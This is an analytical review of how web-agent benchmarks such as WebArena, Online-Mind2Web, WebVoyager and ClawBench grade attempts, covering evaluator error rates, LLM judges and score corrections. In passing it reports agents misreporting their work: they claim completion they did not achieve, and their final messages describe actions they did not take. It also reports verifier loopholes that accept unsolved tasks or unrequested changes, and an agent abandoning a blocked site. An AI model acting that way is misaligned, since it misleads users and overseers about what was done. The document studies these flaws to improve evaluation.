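An evaluator can reject an attempt that succeeded (a false negative) or accept one that failed (a false positive). WebArena's phrase matching can make both errors, as with the forum posts about needing a car in New York. False negatives lower a success rate and false positives raise it, so the two can cancel out.

### The arithmetic of wrong verdicts

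Let $\theta$ be the true success rate. The evaluator's sensitivity $s$ is the share of successful attempts that it accepts, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. The measured success rate $m$ is then

$$m = \theta s + (1 - \theta) f$$

In a human review of WebArena-Lite, the evaluator had accepted 51 of 165 attempts (30.9%), and reviewers found 12 more successes among the attempts it had rejected. If all 51 accepted attempts were real successes, then the true rate was 63 out of 165, or 38.2%, and the sensitivity was 51/63, or 81%:

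$$0.382 \times 0.81 + 0.618 \times 0 = 0.309$$

If the evaluator had also accepted 12 of the 102 real failures, a false-positive rate of 11.8%, the measured success rate would have matched the true rate of 38.2%. Yet 24 of the 165 verdicts would have been wrong.

Whether errors raise or lower a score also depends on how good the agent is. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a web benchmark, reports that its checker has a false-positive rate of 4.4% and a false-negative rate of 19.0%. A checker with these rates would overstate the success rate of any agent that really succeeds less than about 19% of the time and understate it for any better agent.

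If two agents face the same error rates, errors also shrink the measured gap between them to the true gap multiplied by $s - f$. With a sensitivity of 81% and no false positives, a true ten-point lead is measured as about eight points. If the error rates differ between the agents, the worse agent can score higher.

### The missed successes on WebArena-Lite

The 12 missed successes come from *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the software company Techtouch and the Institute of Science Tokyo. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings, and people reviewed the attempts that the evaluator rejected. In every setting, the model compared the result of each action with the intended result and updated a written memory. In two settings, it also had a guide to most of the tasks, with hints such as which report to open and which dates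 to enter.

Reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the site, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had done the task. They accepted equivalent wording, harmless extra text, and a different order if the task didn't ask for a particular one. They didn't accept the agent's claim that it had finished. In one task, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it, so they still counted the attempt as a failure.

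| Setting | Step limit | Accepted by the evaluator | Successes after review | Implied sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 | 84 |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 | 80 |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 | 75 |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 | 81 |

*Out of 165 tasks. The last column is a calculation that assumes no false positives.*

Reviewers found 47 missed successes, which raised the four scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In the evaluator's results, the agent without a guide appeared to do worse with a longer step limit, dropping from 49 successes to 43. After review, the numbers were 58 and 57, so wrong verdicts accounted for almost all of the drop. The guide appeared to add no successes under the short limit and eight under the long one, but after review it added three and six. Even those gains may be chance, because each task had only one run per setting.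 Under the longer limit of 25 steps, 20 tasks succeeded only with the guide and 14 succeeded only without it.

The researchers also measured how far each attempt got. They divided a task into subgoals that a reviewer could check, and defined progress after step $t$ as

$$P(t) = \frac{\text{subgoals verified after step } t}{\text{all subgoals of the task}}$$

Progress can fall, for example if the agent overwrites a correct entry. To find the steps worth checking, the researchers used the progress estimates in the agent's memory, which were usable for 91 of the 165 tasks in the best setting. By these estimates, the first action brought the agent an average of 23.6 percentage points closer to finishing, the second 19.0 and the sixth 4.2.

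The agent's estimates were too optimistic. In seven of the 102 failed attempts, it claimed to have completed everything. Reviewers could check the progress of 40 attempts that ran out of steps. At their furthest point, these attempts had met 56.2% of their subgoals on average. Eight reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%.

Scrolling up and down without finding anything new was the main cause of 32 of the 102 failures. In 13 others, the agent ran out of steps before reaching the page or state it needed, and in another 13 it answered too early. Invalid commands were the main cause of nine failures, and unfinished forms of eight.

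### Fifteen percent of recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures by older agents on five benchmarks. Two language models labelled all of them from the screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people separately labelled 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Actually successes | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts (%) |
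|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3 |

All five of WebArena's wrong verdicts came from answer matching. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where a search engine's error page or a CAPTCHA can make a task impossible. WorkArena's tasks take place in business software from ServiceNow, and its programs check the records the agent saves. OSWorld tests desktop computer use.

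The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Based on 95% intervals, 10% to 42% of WebArena's failure verdicts could be wrong, as could up to 14% of WorkArena's. Reviewers reversed 8% to 11% of the failure verdicts on WebArena-Lite, near the bottom of the WebArena range.

Reviewers also disagree about how many verdicts are wrong. On the 104 attempts that everyone labelled, the share judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the language models to 20.2% for one group of people. These attempts included all the disputed cases, so disagreement would be lower on a random sample. The two language models also found fewer false negatives when they had no screenshots, eight and six instead of 14 and 10.

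Of the 122 real failures, 36 came from repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". In another 20, the agent got stuck in a planning loop, and in 18 it ignored part of the instruction. Dong and colleagues attribute 39.3% of the failures to not checking results, 35.2% to planning, and 13.9% to carrying out actions, such as clicking the wrong button. The most common cause on WebArena-Lite was also a kind of repetition, although GPT-5.5 is much newer than most models in this sample.

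### Reviewing only failures can only raise a score

Neither of these audits examined attempts that the evaluator had accepted. A reviewer who sees only rejected attempts can find successes that the evaluator missed, but can't lower the score. Correcting the score this way assumes that $f$ is zero.

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 recorded attempts, regardless of the original verdict. All of the web attempts that Dong and colleagues reviewed come from this collection. WebArena's checks had a precision of 79.0%, meaning that the experts judged 79.0% of the attempts they accepted to be successful.

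If the same were true of the best setting on WebArena-Lite, about 11 of its 51 accepted attempts would be failures. Subtracting those and adding the 12 missed successes gives 52 successes, or 31.5%, which is almost the original score. This isn't an estimate of GPT-5.5's true success rate, because the agents and the sets of tasks differ. But the correction to 38.2% assumes that all 51 accepted attempts were real successes, which nobody has tested. The cotomi Act evaluation on WebArena avoided this problem by having people check every verdict.

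### Accepting work that wasn't done

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates task validity from outcome validity and includes a checklist for finding false positives and other flaws. One item is whether an agent could pass a phrase-matching test by listing every possible answer. Another is whether a check of a site's state also covers things that should not have changed. Zhu, Jin and their colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven.

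By one estimate, WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because it checks answers by matching phrases and partly because its LLM judge accepted an empty reply to impossible tasks. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. In those tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the program checks only that the database is unchanged.

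Recent work finds similar problems in newer benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the checks for 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam accept a wrong result or reject a correct one. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, a solution with part of the code removed gets full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites another 2026 project that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks. These results show what an evaluator can be made to accept, but they don't show how often ordinary agents benefit, because in most failed attempts the agent isn't looking for a gap in the checks.

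Abrich tested for a less obvious false positive, in which an agent does the task but also makes a change nobody asked for. Abrich added an error by hand to a correct attempt, then checked the saved data to confirm that the error took effect. WorkArena's checker rejected 84 of 93 attempts with missing work, and the other nine were harmless because the form's default value was already right. But when the checker ran once, after the form was submitted, it accepted all 36 attempts that filled in an extra field. Running it after every entry caught many of these, but not if the agent filled in a text field last.

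Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among the 24 WorkArena failures they reviewed, and the experts in AgentRewardBench judged that all of the accepted attempts had succeeded. Abrich's result is compatible with both, since a checker can do well on the attempts that agents happened to make and still have a gap. Abrich designed the extra changes after reading the checker's code, so the 36 acceptances aren't an estimate of how often the error occurs. The gap matters more when researchers use a checker's verdict as a training reward, because training then doesn't discourage the unwanted change.

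### Repairing WebArena's checks

*WebArena Verified* audited WebArena's tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. Its new method of comparing answers with the reference depends on the type of answer. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the task is to give the number of orders for each month from January to May, and one agent writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The program converts these to full month names before comparing them with the reference, so the abbreviations no longer matter and no LLM judge is needed.

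Agents must also submit their answer in a fixed format that states what kind of task they performed and how it ended. In the original WebArena, an agent could pass a task that asked for data from a page just by opening that page. In the new version, the agent fails unless it reports the data. For an impossible task, the agent must give the reason, for example that something doesn't exist or that the user lacks permission, instead of just answering "N/A".

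The program checks an agent's actions by reading a saved record of the traffic between the browser and the site, so researchers can correct a check and rescore old attempts without running the agent again.

These changes reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent for which the designers give a result. That is a modest improvement, and it is weak evidence about other agents. The designers report no matching figure for false positives, although several of the changes should reduce them. Readers may also confuse versions, since the shorter "Hard" set has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in the online documentation.

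One shared set of corrections to a benchmark is better than separate corrections by each developer. *Surfer 2* (2025) made its own corrections to 71 WebArena tasks and changed how the answers were judged. The corrections may well be right, but a score that uses them isn't comparable with scores from the original checks.

### Language models as judges

AgentRewardBench tested 12 LLM judges against expert labels, and none had a precision above 70%. So at least three in ten of the attempts each judge marked as successful were failures according to the experts. The benchmarks' own programs had a precision of 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

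Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge for their live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and the judge keeps only the relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the attempt succeeded, based on the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

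Before WebJudge, the models that judged an agent's success were given either only the last screenshot, which may not show an important step, or so many screenshots that they lost track. WebJudge does not use the agent's final message, because it sometimes describes actions the agent didn't take.

Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts by six agents, compared with 78.7% for the judge from WebVoyager, an older live benchmark. Although WebJudge disagreed with people on 14.3% of verdicts, its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of only 3.8 points, because many of the errors cancelled out. For OpenAI's agent Operator, people counted 61.3% of attempts as successes and WebJudge 58.3%, with 83.7% agreement. On 300 tasks, these figures imply about 29 false negatives and 20 false positives, a net difference of nine.

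Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench attempts. This makes it possible to calculate both error rates for WebArena's checks and several judges on the same attempts:

| Evaluator | Success rate (%) | Precision (%) | Sensitivity (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38.3 | – | – | – |
| WebArena's checks | 26.1 | 79.0 | 54 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, reading the accessibility tree | 48.6 | 70.2 | 89 | 23 |
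| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 43.5 | 72.6 | 83 | 19 |
| WebJudge-7B | 35.8 | 77.5 | 72 | 13 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 27.4 | 81.2 | 58 | 8 |

*The precision figures are from Xue and colleagues. The other figures are calculations from their results for four agents, with each agent counted equally.*

WebJudge with o4-mini has the highest precision but misses so many successes that the success rate it reports is almost 11 points too low. WebJudge-7B, which uses a small model to select the screenshots, produces more false positives, but the rate it reports is much closer to the experts' rate.

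WebArena's checks also ranked the agents differently from the experts. The experts counted 55.1% of attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as successes, 42.3% by GPT-4o and 33.3% by Qwen2.5-VL. The checks gave success rates of 30.8%, 25.6% and 29.5%, respectively, which cut Claude's lead over Qwen from 22 points to one and put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. All three versions of WebJudge ranked the agents in the same order as the experts.

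### Judges in 2026

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues tested WebJudge on a new set of human-labeled attempts in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). They report false-positive rates of at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge, compared with 1% to 8% for their own Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria before seeing the attempt, picks screenshots for each criterion separately, and checks for actions the user didn't request, such as buying a warranty. It scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the result, so an agent that is blocked by a login wall can do well on the first score and fail the second.

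The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But its developers also built the test set, and the verifier uses GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those used in the standard versions of the other two judges, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a better design from that of a better model.

Long tasks are still difficult to judge. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing pairs of similar desktop tasks. Half of the recordings have more than about 120 steps. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces a failure that looks like competent work, such as a logo with a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle.

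The best judge on the hard part of the set, GPT-5.5 using the coding agent Codex, accepted 71.8% of the valid attempts and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones, an average of 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole recording at once, averaged 77.6%, but it accepted 93.8% of the valid attempts and rejected only 61.5% of the invalid ones. By the identity above, an agent that really succeeds at half of such tasks would score 41% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 66% with Qwen. The choice of judge would change the score by 25 points, although the judges' average accuracies differ by only 3.3 points.

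Other judges had often been wrong on these tasks, so errors should be less common on an ordinary benchmark. On the easier part of the set, GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% and Qwen 96.0%.

### Correcting the score with a formula

If both error rates are known, it is possible to solve the identity for the true success rate:

$$\theta = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a method from epidemiology for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of attempts, estimating the two rates from those labels, and reporting the corrected score with a margin of error.

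The correction magnifies any uncertainty in the measured success rate. WebArena's checks in the table have a sensitivity of 54% and a false-positive rate of 9%. The correction divides by the difference between them, 0.45, so a one-point change in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by more than two points.

The error rates also have to be measured on the agent being scored. If the checks had a sensitivity of 54% for every agent, none could score above 54%, but agents had scored above 70% on WebArena by 2026. The checks must therefore have recognised a much larger share of those agents' successes, perhaps because newer agents are better at writing answers in the expected form.

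*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one correction for several models can bias a comparison between them. In the WebArena-Lite results, for example, the evaluator recognised 192 of 239 successes (80.3%) across all four settings. Dividing the scores of the agent without a guide by that average gives about 61 successes with 15 steps and 54 with 25, so the longer limit still appears to reduce success, but the reviewers counted 58 and 57. Correcting this comparison requires reviewing a sample from each setting.

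### Which evaluator suits which task

A program that accepts different formats is usually the best way to check a short answer of a known type, such as a date, a price or a name. It costs little to run and, unlike some LLM judges, gives the same verdict every time. *Veritas* found that the LLM judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool use, changed its verdict on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks. In the web benchmark *TimeWarp* (2026), programs that check answers this way agreed with an LLM judge 99.87% of the time, and the designers kept the judge mainly for two subjective tasks.

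Programs also work better than an LLM judge when success depends on saved data that a screenshot may not show. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of evaluator with people on 120 attempts at computer tasks. The programs agreed with people on 113 attempts, and the LLM judge agreed on 95. These were finished programs that the designers had written for their own tasks, so a hastily written one might do no better than the LLM judge.

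An LLM judge is more useful on the live web, where the tester can't read the site's database, and for tasks with many acceptable results. It needs the screenshots as well as the agent's account of what it did. Its developers should publish both how often it passes failed runs and how often it fails successful ones, because a single agreement figure doesn't show which error is more common.

Human review is expensive, but it is the only direct way to estimate the other methods' errors, and it is worth paying for when two agents' scores are close. Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In AgentRewardBench, the experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time, so a judge that matches one expert's verdicts 90% of the time may already be about as reliable as a second expert.

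## Do scores on copied websites predict success on the live web?

Even a perfect evaluator measures only how an agent did on the websites in the test. WebShop and WebArena use copies of websites, and an agent that does well on a copy may still fail on the live site.

### What copies leave out and live tests give up

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room. On a copied website, the same rooms are available every time and the agent is already logged in. On the real site, rooms sell out, a pop-up may cover the page, and the agent may have to log in or get past a check meant to block bots. A mistaken booking there also costs the user money.

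Real sites also vary by country. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ESPN, a sports site that may show or hide ice hockey on its front page depending on the visitor's location. In the European Union, the agent may first have to deal with a cookie notice.

Live tests have their own problems. Two agents may see different versions of a site, correct answers change, and a tester can't let agents place the same order a hundred times. More than 75 tasks in WebVoyager, a live benchmark from 2024, have fixed dates, many of which have passed. Testers move the dates forward, but a date several months away takes more clicks in a calendar, so the choice of date changes the difficulty. In another WebVoyager task, the agent has to find locksmiths that are "open now", and the answer depends on the hour.

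Websites also change in ways that make tasks impossible. The data page for *Online-Mind2Web*, a newer live benchmark, lists 46 of the benchmark's 300 tasks as replaced between November 2025 and January 2026. Most had stopped working or involved sites that now use CAPTCHAs. Three of the 46 were themselves replacements from April 2025. New tasks are meant to use the same site as the old ones and be similar in length, but scores from before and after these changes don't come from exactly the same test.

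### Two live benchmarks, two very different results

By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager's 643 tasks. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were that good and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They took 167 tasks unchanged from Mind2Web and 34 from Mind2Web-Live, rewrote 24 others and added 75 new ones. They left out websites with strong protection against automated visitors.

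A task counts as easy if a person needed at most five steps (83 tasks), medium if they needed six to ten (143), and hard if they needed more (74). Every task starts on a given website, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 83.1 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 61.3 |
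| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 55.4 | 26.6 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 28.0 |

*Success rate (%) in early 2025, judged by people. Operator's medium and hard figures are calculations from the published averages.*

The agents worked under different conditions. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had 25 steps per task and Claude 3.7 had 50, while Operator ran in OpenAI's own browser. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, so with a 25-step limit it would probably have failed some of the longer ones.

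Choosing the wrong filter or sorting option, or none at all, accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. A good copy of a website could also test that skill, so most of Operator's failures had little to do with the sites being live, although the benchmark had already excluded the best-protected sites.

The same agents had much higher scores on WebVoyager, where Browser Use reported 89% and OpenAI reported 87% for Operator. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both use live websites, so copied websites can't explain the gap. To find out how easy WebVoyager was, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that made one Google search, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without clicking on anything within the website. It completed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. On 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, it completed 22% overall, nearly half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

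WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a language model generated many of its tasks from a smaller set of examples. Its language-model judge counts many failed attempts as successes.

### The Online-Mind2Web leaderboard in late 2026

The best agents now complete almost all of the tasks. The scores in this table, from November 2026, come from human reviewers.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
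|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 97.7 |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 100 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Yutori Navigator n1 | 90.1 | 76.2 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1 | 71.3 | 55.4 | 69.0 |

*Success rate (%), from Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*.*

The top two agents are one task apart. Another company, Blink, reports a perfect score but is not in the list. The list includes an agent called ACT-2, at 57.3%, but its figures match its 2025 predecessor's in every column, which looks like a copying mistake.

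A full review costs the developer $3,500, part of which goes to the university group behind the benchmark. Kohli (2026) announced this arrangement in July in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. Several reviewers judge each attempt from recordings that the developer submits. They can confirm that a recording shows a success, but not how many earlier runs the developer discarded or how long it spent adjusting the agent to these tasks. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the leaderboard, asks developers not to train on the tasks. Despite these limitations, human-checked scores above 97% are strong evidence that the best agents can do this kind of task on live websites.

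The leaderboard ranks automatic scores separately, but other lists don't. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* list, last updated in April 2026, puts Browser Use Cloud first at 97.0% and GPT-5.4 second at 93.0%. Browser Use's developers wrote their own LLM judge for the test, and OpenAI used a different one based on screenshots. Steel doesn't name the judge for the next three entries, which scored between 88% and 91%.

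For four agents, Steel gives both a human score and one from WebJudge, the LLM judge that Xue and colleagues built:

| Agent | People (%) | WebJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator n1 | 78.7 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0 | 47.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 |

WebJudge scored the first three agents 12 to 14 points lower than human graders did, but scored Claude 4.5 four points higher, which moved it from last place to second. A ranking that mixes human and WebJudge scores can therefore put agents in the wrong order.

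Princeton's leaderboard for the same benchmark, *Online Mind2Web*, has a top score of only 42.33%, for GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold. The leaderboard no longer adds new models, and its most recent model dates from August 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current agents perform.

### Operator at 87% and at 68.6%

WebVoyager scores have also kept rising, and Steel listed a top score of 98.5% in July 2026. Akkil and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that developers had tested their agents in very different ways.

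| Agent | Reported success (%) | Tasks left out | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2 | none | one person per task |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8 | 8 | a program |
| Operator | 87 | unknown number | unknown |
| Browser Use | 89 | 55 | a program, then people for its failures |
| Project Mariner, with tree search | 90.5 | unknown number | three people per task |

Browser Use's developers left out 55 tasks as impossible, but the audit found that many were merely difficult. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. Agent-E's developers ran their tests from India and counted a CAPTCHA as a failure. Most of the others reported neither their location nor how they handled blocking.

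Akkil and colleagues then wrote a revised benchmark of 535 tasks, called Emergence WebVoyager, with common rules:

- Each task names a website, and an agent that finishes the task on a different one fails.
- A program sets the dates relative to the day of the test, for example a hotel stay that starts in 20 days.
- A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent.
- Testers may repeat an attempt after an outside problem, such as a website outage, but not after the agent's own mistake or crash.
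- Two people judge each attempt against written criteria for that task.

The two judges agreed on 95.9% of the verdicts. Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com. Each site had only 35 tasks, so the Booking.com figure has a standard error of about eight points, but the gap between the two sites is too large to be due to chance.

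The gap between 68.6% and OpenAI's 87% doesn't have to mean that OpenAI inflated its result, because the new test is harder. Akkil and colleagues judged that about 15% of the original tasks were too easy, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, and about 10% of the new benchmark's tasks require deeper reasoning, more steps or changing content. Suppose that Operator completed all of the easy tasks in OpenAI's test. Its success rate on the rest would then have been

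$$\frac{87 - 15}{85} \approx 84.7\%$$

If it also failed all the harder tasks in the new test, its total would be $0.9 \times 84.7 \approx 76.2\%$. So even on these extreme assumptions, the change in tasks explains about 11 of the 18 points, provided the remaining tasks were as hard as before.

The other seven or eight points must have a different cause. It may be the rule about websites, because an agent in the original test could leave a difficult site and find the answer through Google. The sites or Operator may have changed between the two tests. OpenAI may also have left out tasks that Operator found hard, or accepted attempts that stricter judges would reject. CAPTCHAs are a less likely cause because people could solve them. OpenAI did not publish enough about its test to separate these explanations. Akkil and several of the other researchers work for the company behind Agent-E, a rival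 to Operator, so they have an interest in the result too.

### Orders that never go through

In Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager, agents mostly have to find things. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can place orders, book appointments and submit applications on live websites. It has 153 tasks on 144 sites, including one to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets through DoorDash with the fastest delivery.

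A person first works through the task and identifies the message from the browser that would place the order. When an agent tries to send that message, software records it and stops it from reaching DoorDash, so no food is bought. Everything before that point happens on the real site. The software stopped the right message in every human run and never blocked ordinary browsing. The researchers excluded tasks with several irreversible steps because the method works only if a single message commits the user.

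An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's attempt with the human one, though the agent may take a different route. All eight models used the same scaffold, OpenClaw, with a 30-minute limit.

| Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 |
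| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3 |

Every model failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks. The researchers examined 26 of the best model's failures. Eight involved protection against automated visitors and five involved a login or sign-up page, both of which copied websites usually leave out. In seven, the agent completed most of the task but stopped before the final submission. On a skincare site, for instance, it put the right products in the basket and was still typing the street address when the attempt ended. In four others, it picked the wrong version of a product, a mistake that WebShop's agents also make.

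An agent may also respond badly to being blocked. GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on Zillow, which required it to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. After several failed attempts, it moved to a different rental site and never applied for anything.

Together, these success rates amount to 215 successes in 1,224 attempts. The software captured a final message in only 111 attempts, some of which failed, so at least 104 successes came without one. The rules allow this if the agent completes every step before a permitted end point and something stops it there, so a success does not always mean that the order would have gone through.

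GPT-5.4's score is particularly doubtful. The judge counted 10 successes and a human reviewer counted 13, but they disagreed on 23 of the 153 attempts, which means they did not agree on a single success. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge counted 51 successes and the reviewer 53, and they agreed on 47. GPT-5.4 sent no request to any website in at least half of its attempts, which suggests early stopping or a poor fit with the scaffold more than difficulty with live pages.

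### Finding the way without a search engine

*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. Each attempt starts on a fixed page, and the testing software restricts access to search engines, whereas Xue and colleagues had only told agents not to use Google. This removes the shortcut that worked so well on WebVoyager. The agent has to use the site's own menus, search box and filters, much as an employee would in an unfamiliar company database. Most people would use a search engine on the open web, so an agent that scores low here might still succeed when it is free to use one.

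The researchers tested whether agents could reach the right page, whether they could do so with written instructions for the site, and whether they could both reach the page and give the correct answer.

| Agent | Reach the page | Reach it with instructions | Reach it and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 45.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 28.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 |
| Browser-Use | 24.0 | 31.6 | 11.0 |
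| UI-TARS-1.5 | 16.5 | 24.8 | 8.0 |
| Agent-E | 11.6 | 20.4 | 9.0 |
| SeeAct | 9.2 | 17.1 | 6.0 |

*Success rate (%), judged by people, from Dong and colleagues. The columns use different sets of tasks.*

When the researchers added instructions without changing the tasks, Gemini and Claude each gained about eight points. That gain is small given that a language model had written the instructions from successful attempts at the same tasks, so the agents apparently had trouble carrying out the steps as well as working them out. On the third test, which has only 100 tasks, Gemini completed 43% when it only had to reach the page and 21% when it also had to answer, so it probably misread or missed the information about half the times it reached the page.

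Five of these agents also have scores from human evaluators on Online-Mind2Web, and all five did worse here. Gemini dropped from 69.0% to 37.1% and SeeAct from 30.7% to 9.2%, but Browser Use dropped only from 30.0% to 24.0%. Gemini and Claude came first and second on both benchmarks, while the order of the other three changed. Although the agents may have used different models in the two tests, a score on one set of live websites poorly predicts the score on another.

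### How much carries over from copies?

Several agents and models have scores on both copied and live websites:

| Agent or model | On copies (%) | On live websites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | WebArena: 58.1 | Online-Mind2Web: 61.3; Emergence WebVoyager: 68.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena: 55.1 | Online-Mind2Web: 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | WebArena: 42.3 | Online-Mind2Web: 28.0 to 30.7, in three scaffolds |
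| GPT-5.4 | WebArena-Verified: 67.3 | Online-Mind2Web: 93.0; ClawBench: 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | WebArena-Pro: 29.3 to 48.0, in two scaffolds | ClawBench: 9.8 |

*People judged the WebArena attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and all the live attempts by the first three. The other scores come from programs or LLM judges.*

The close match in the first two rows may be a coincidence rather than a sign that copied sites predict live success, because the tasks have so little in common. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower on the live sites than on WebArena. GPT-5.4 scored far higher on one live benchmark than on copied sites, and far lower on another. The type of task, the scaffold and the evaluator evidently affect scores at least as much as whether the site is a copy.

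Scores on copied websites may predict how agents rank on the live web better than they predict success rates there. Operator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o came in the same order on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web, but three systems are very few. Operator and Claude are only three to five points apart on each benchmark, so their order could be chance, and GPT-4o is so far behind both that it would probably come last on almost any reasonable test. It is unknown whether scores on copied websites can correctly rank closely matched agents.

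There is little direct evidence on whether scores on copied websites predict success on live ones. A direct test would give several agents the same tasks on a website and on its copy, with the same scaffold and evaluator. The closest example is WebShop's small trial on Amazon in 2022. Two trained agents did about as well there as in the simulated shop, but they saw simplified versions of Amazon's pages. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4V and an older model on Mind2Web tasks. GPT-4V did better on both saved pages and live websites, but its lead was much larger on the live ones.

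## What does a single success rate leave out?

Suppose an agent completes 60% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web and every task is graded correctly. The success rate still doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, whether the agent would complete the same tasks again tomorrow, what damage it did along the way, or how much it cost to run.

### How precise is 60%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If an agent completes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

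$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

If an agent completes 60% of 300 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.5% to 65.5%. Halving the interval's width would take 1,200 tasks. The interval accounts only for random variation in which tasks were drawn, not for a biased selection, such as one that leaves out websites with strong protection against bots.

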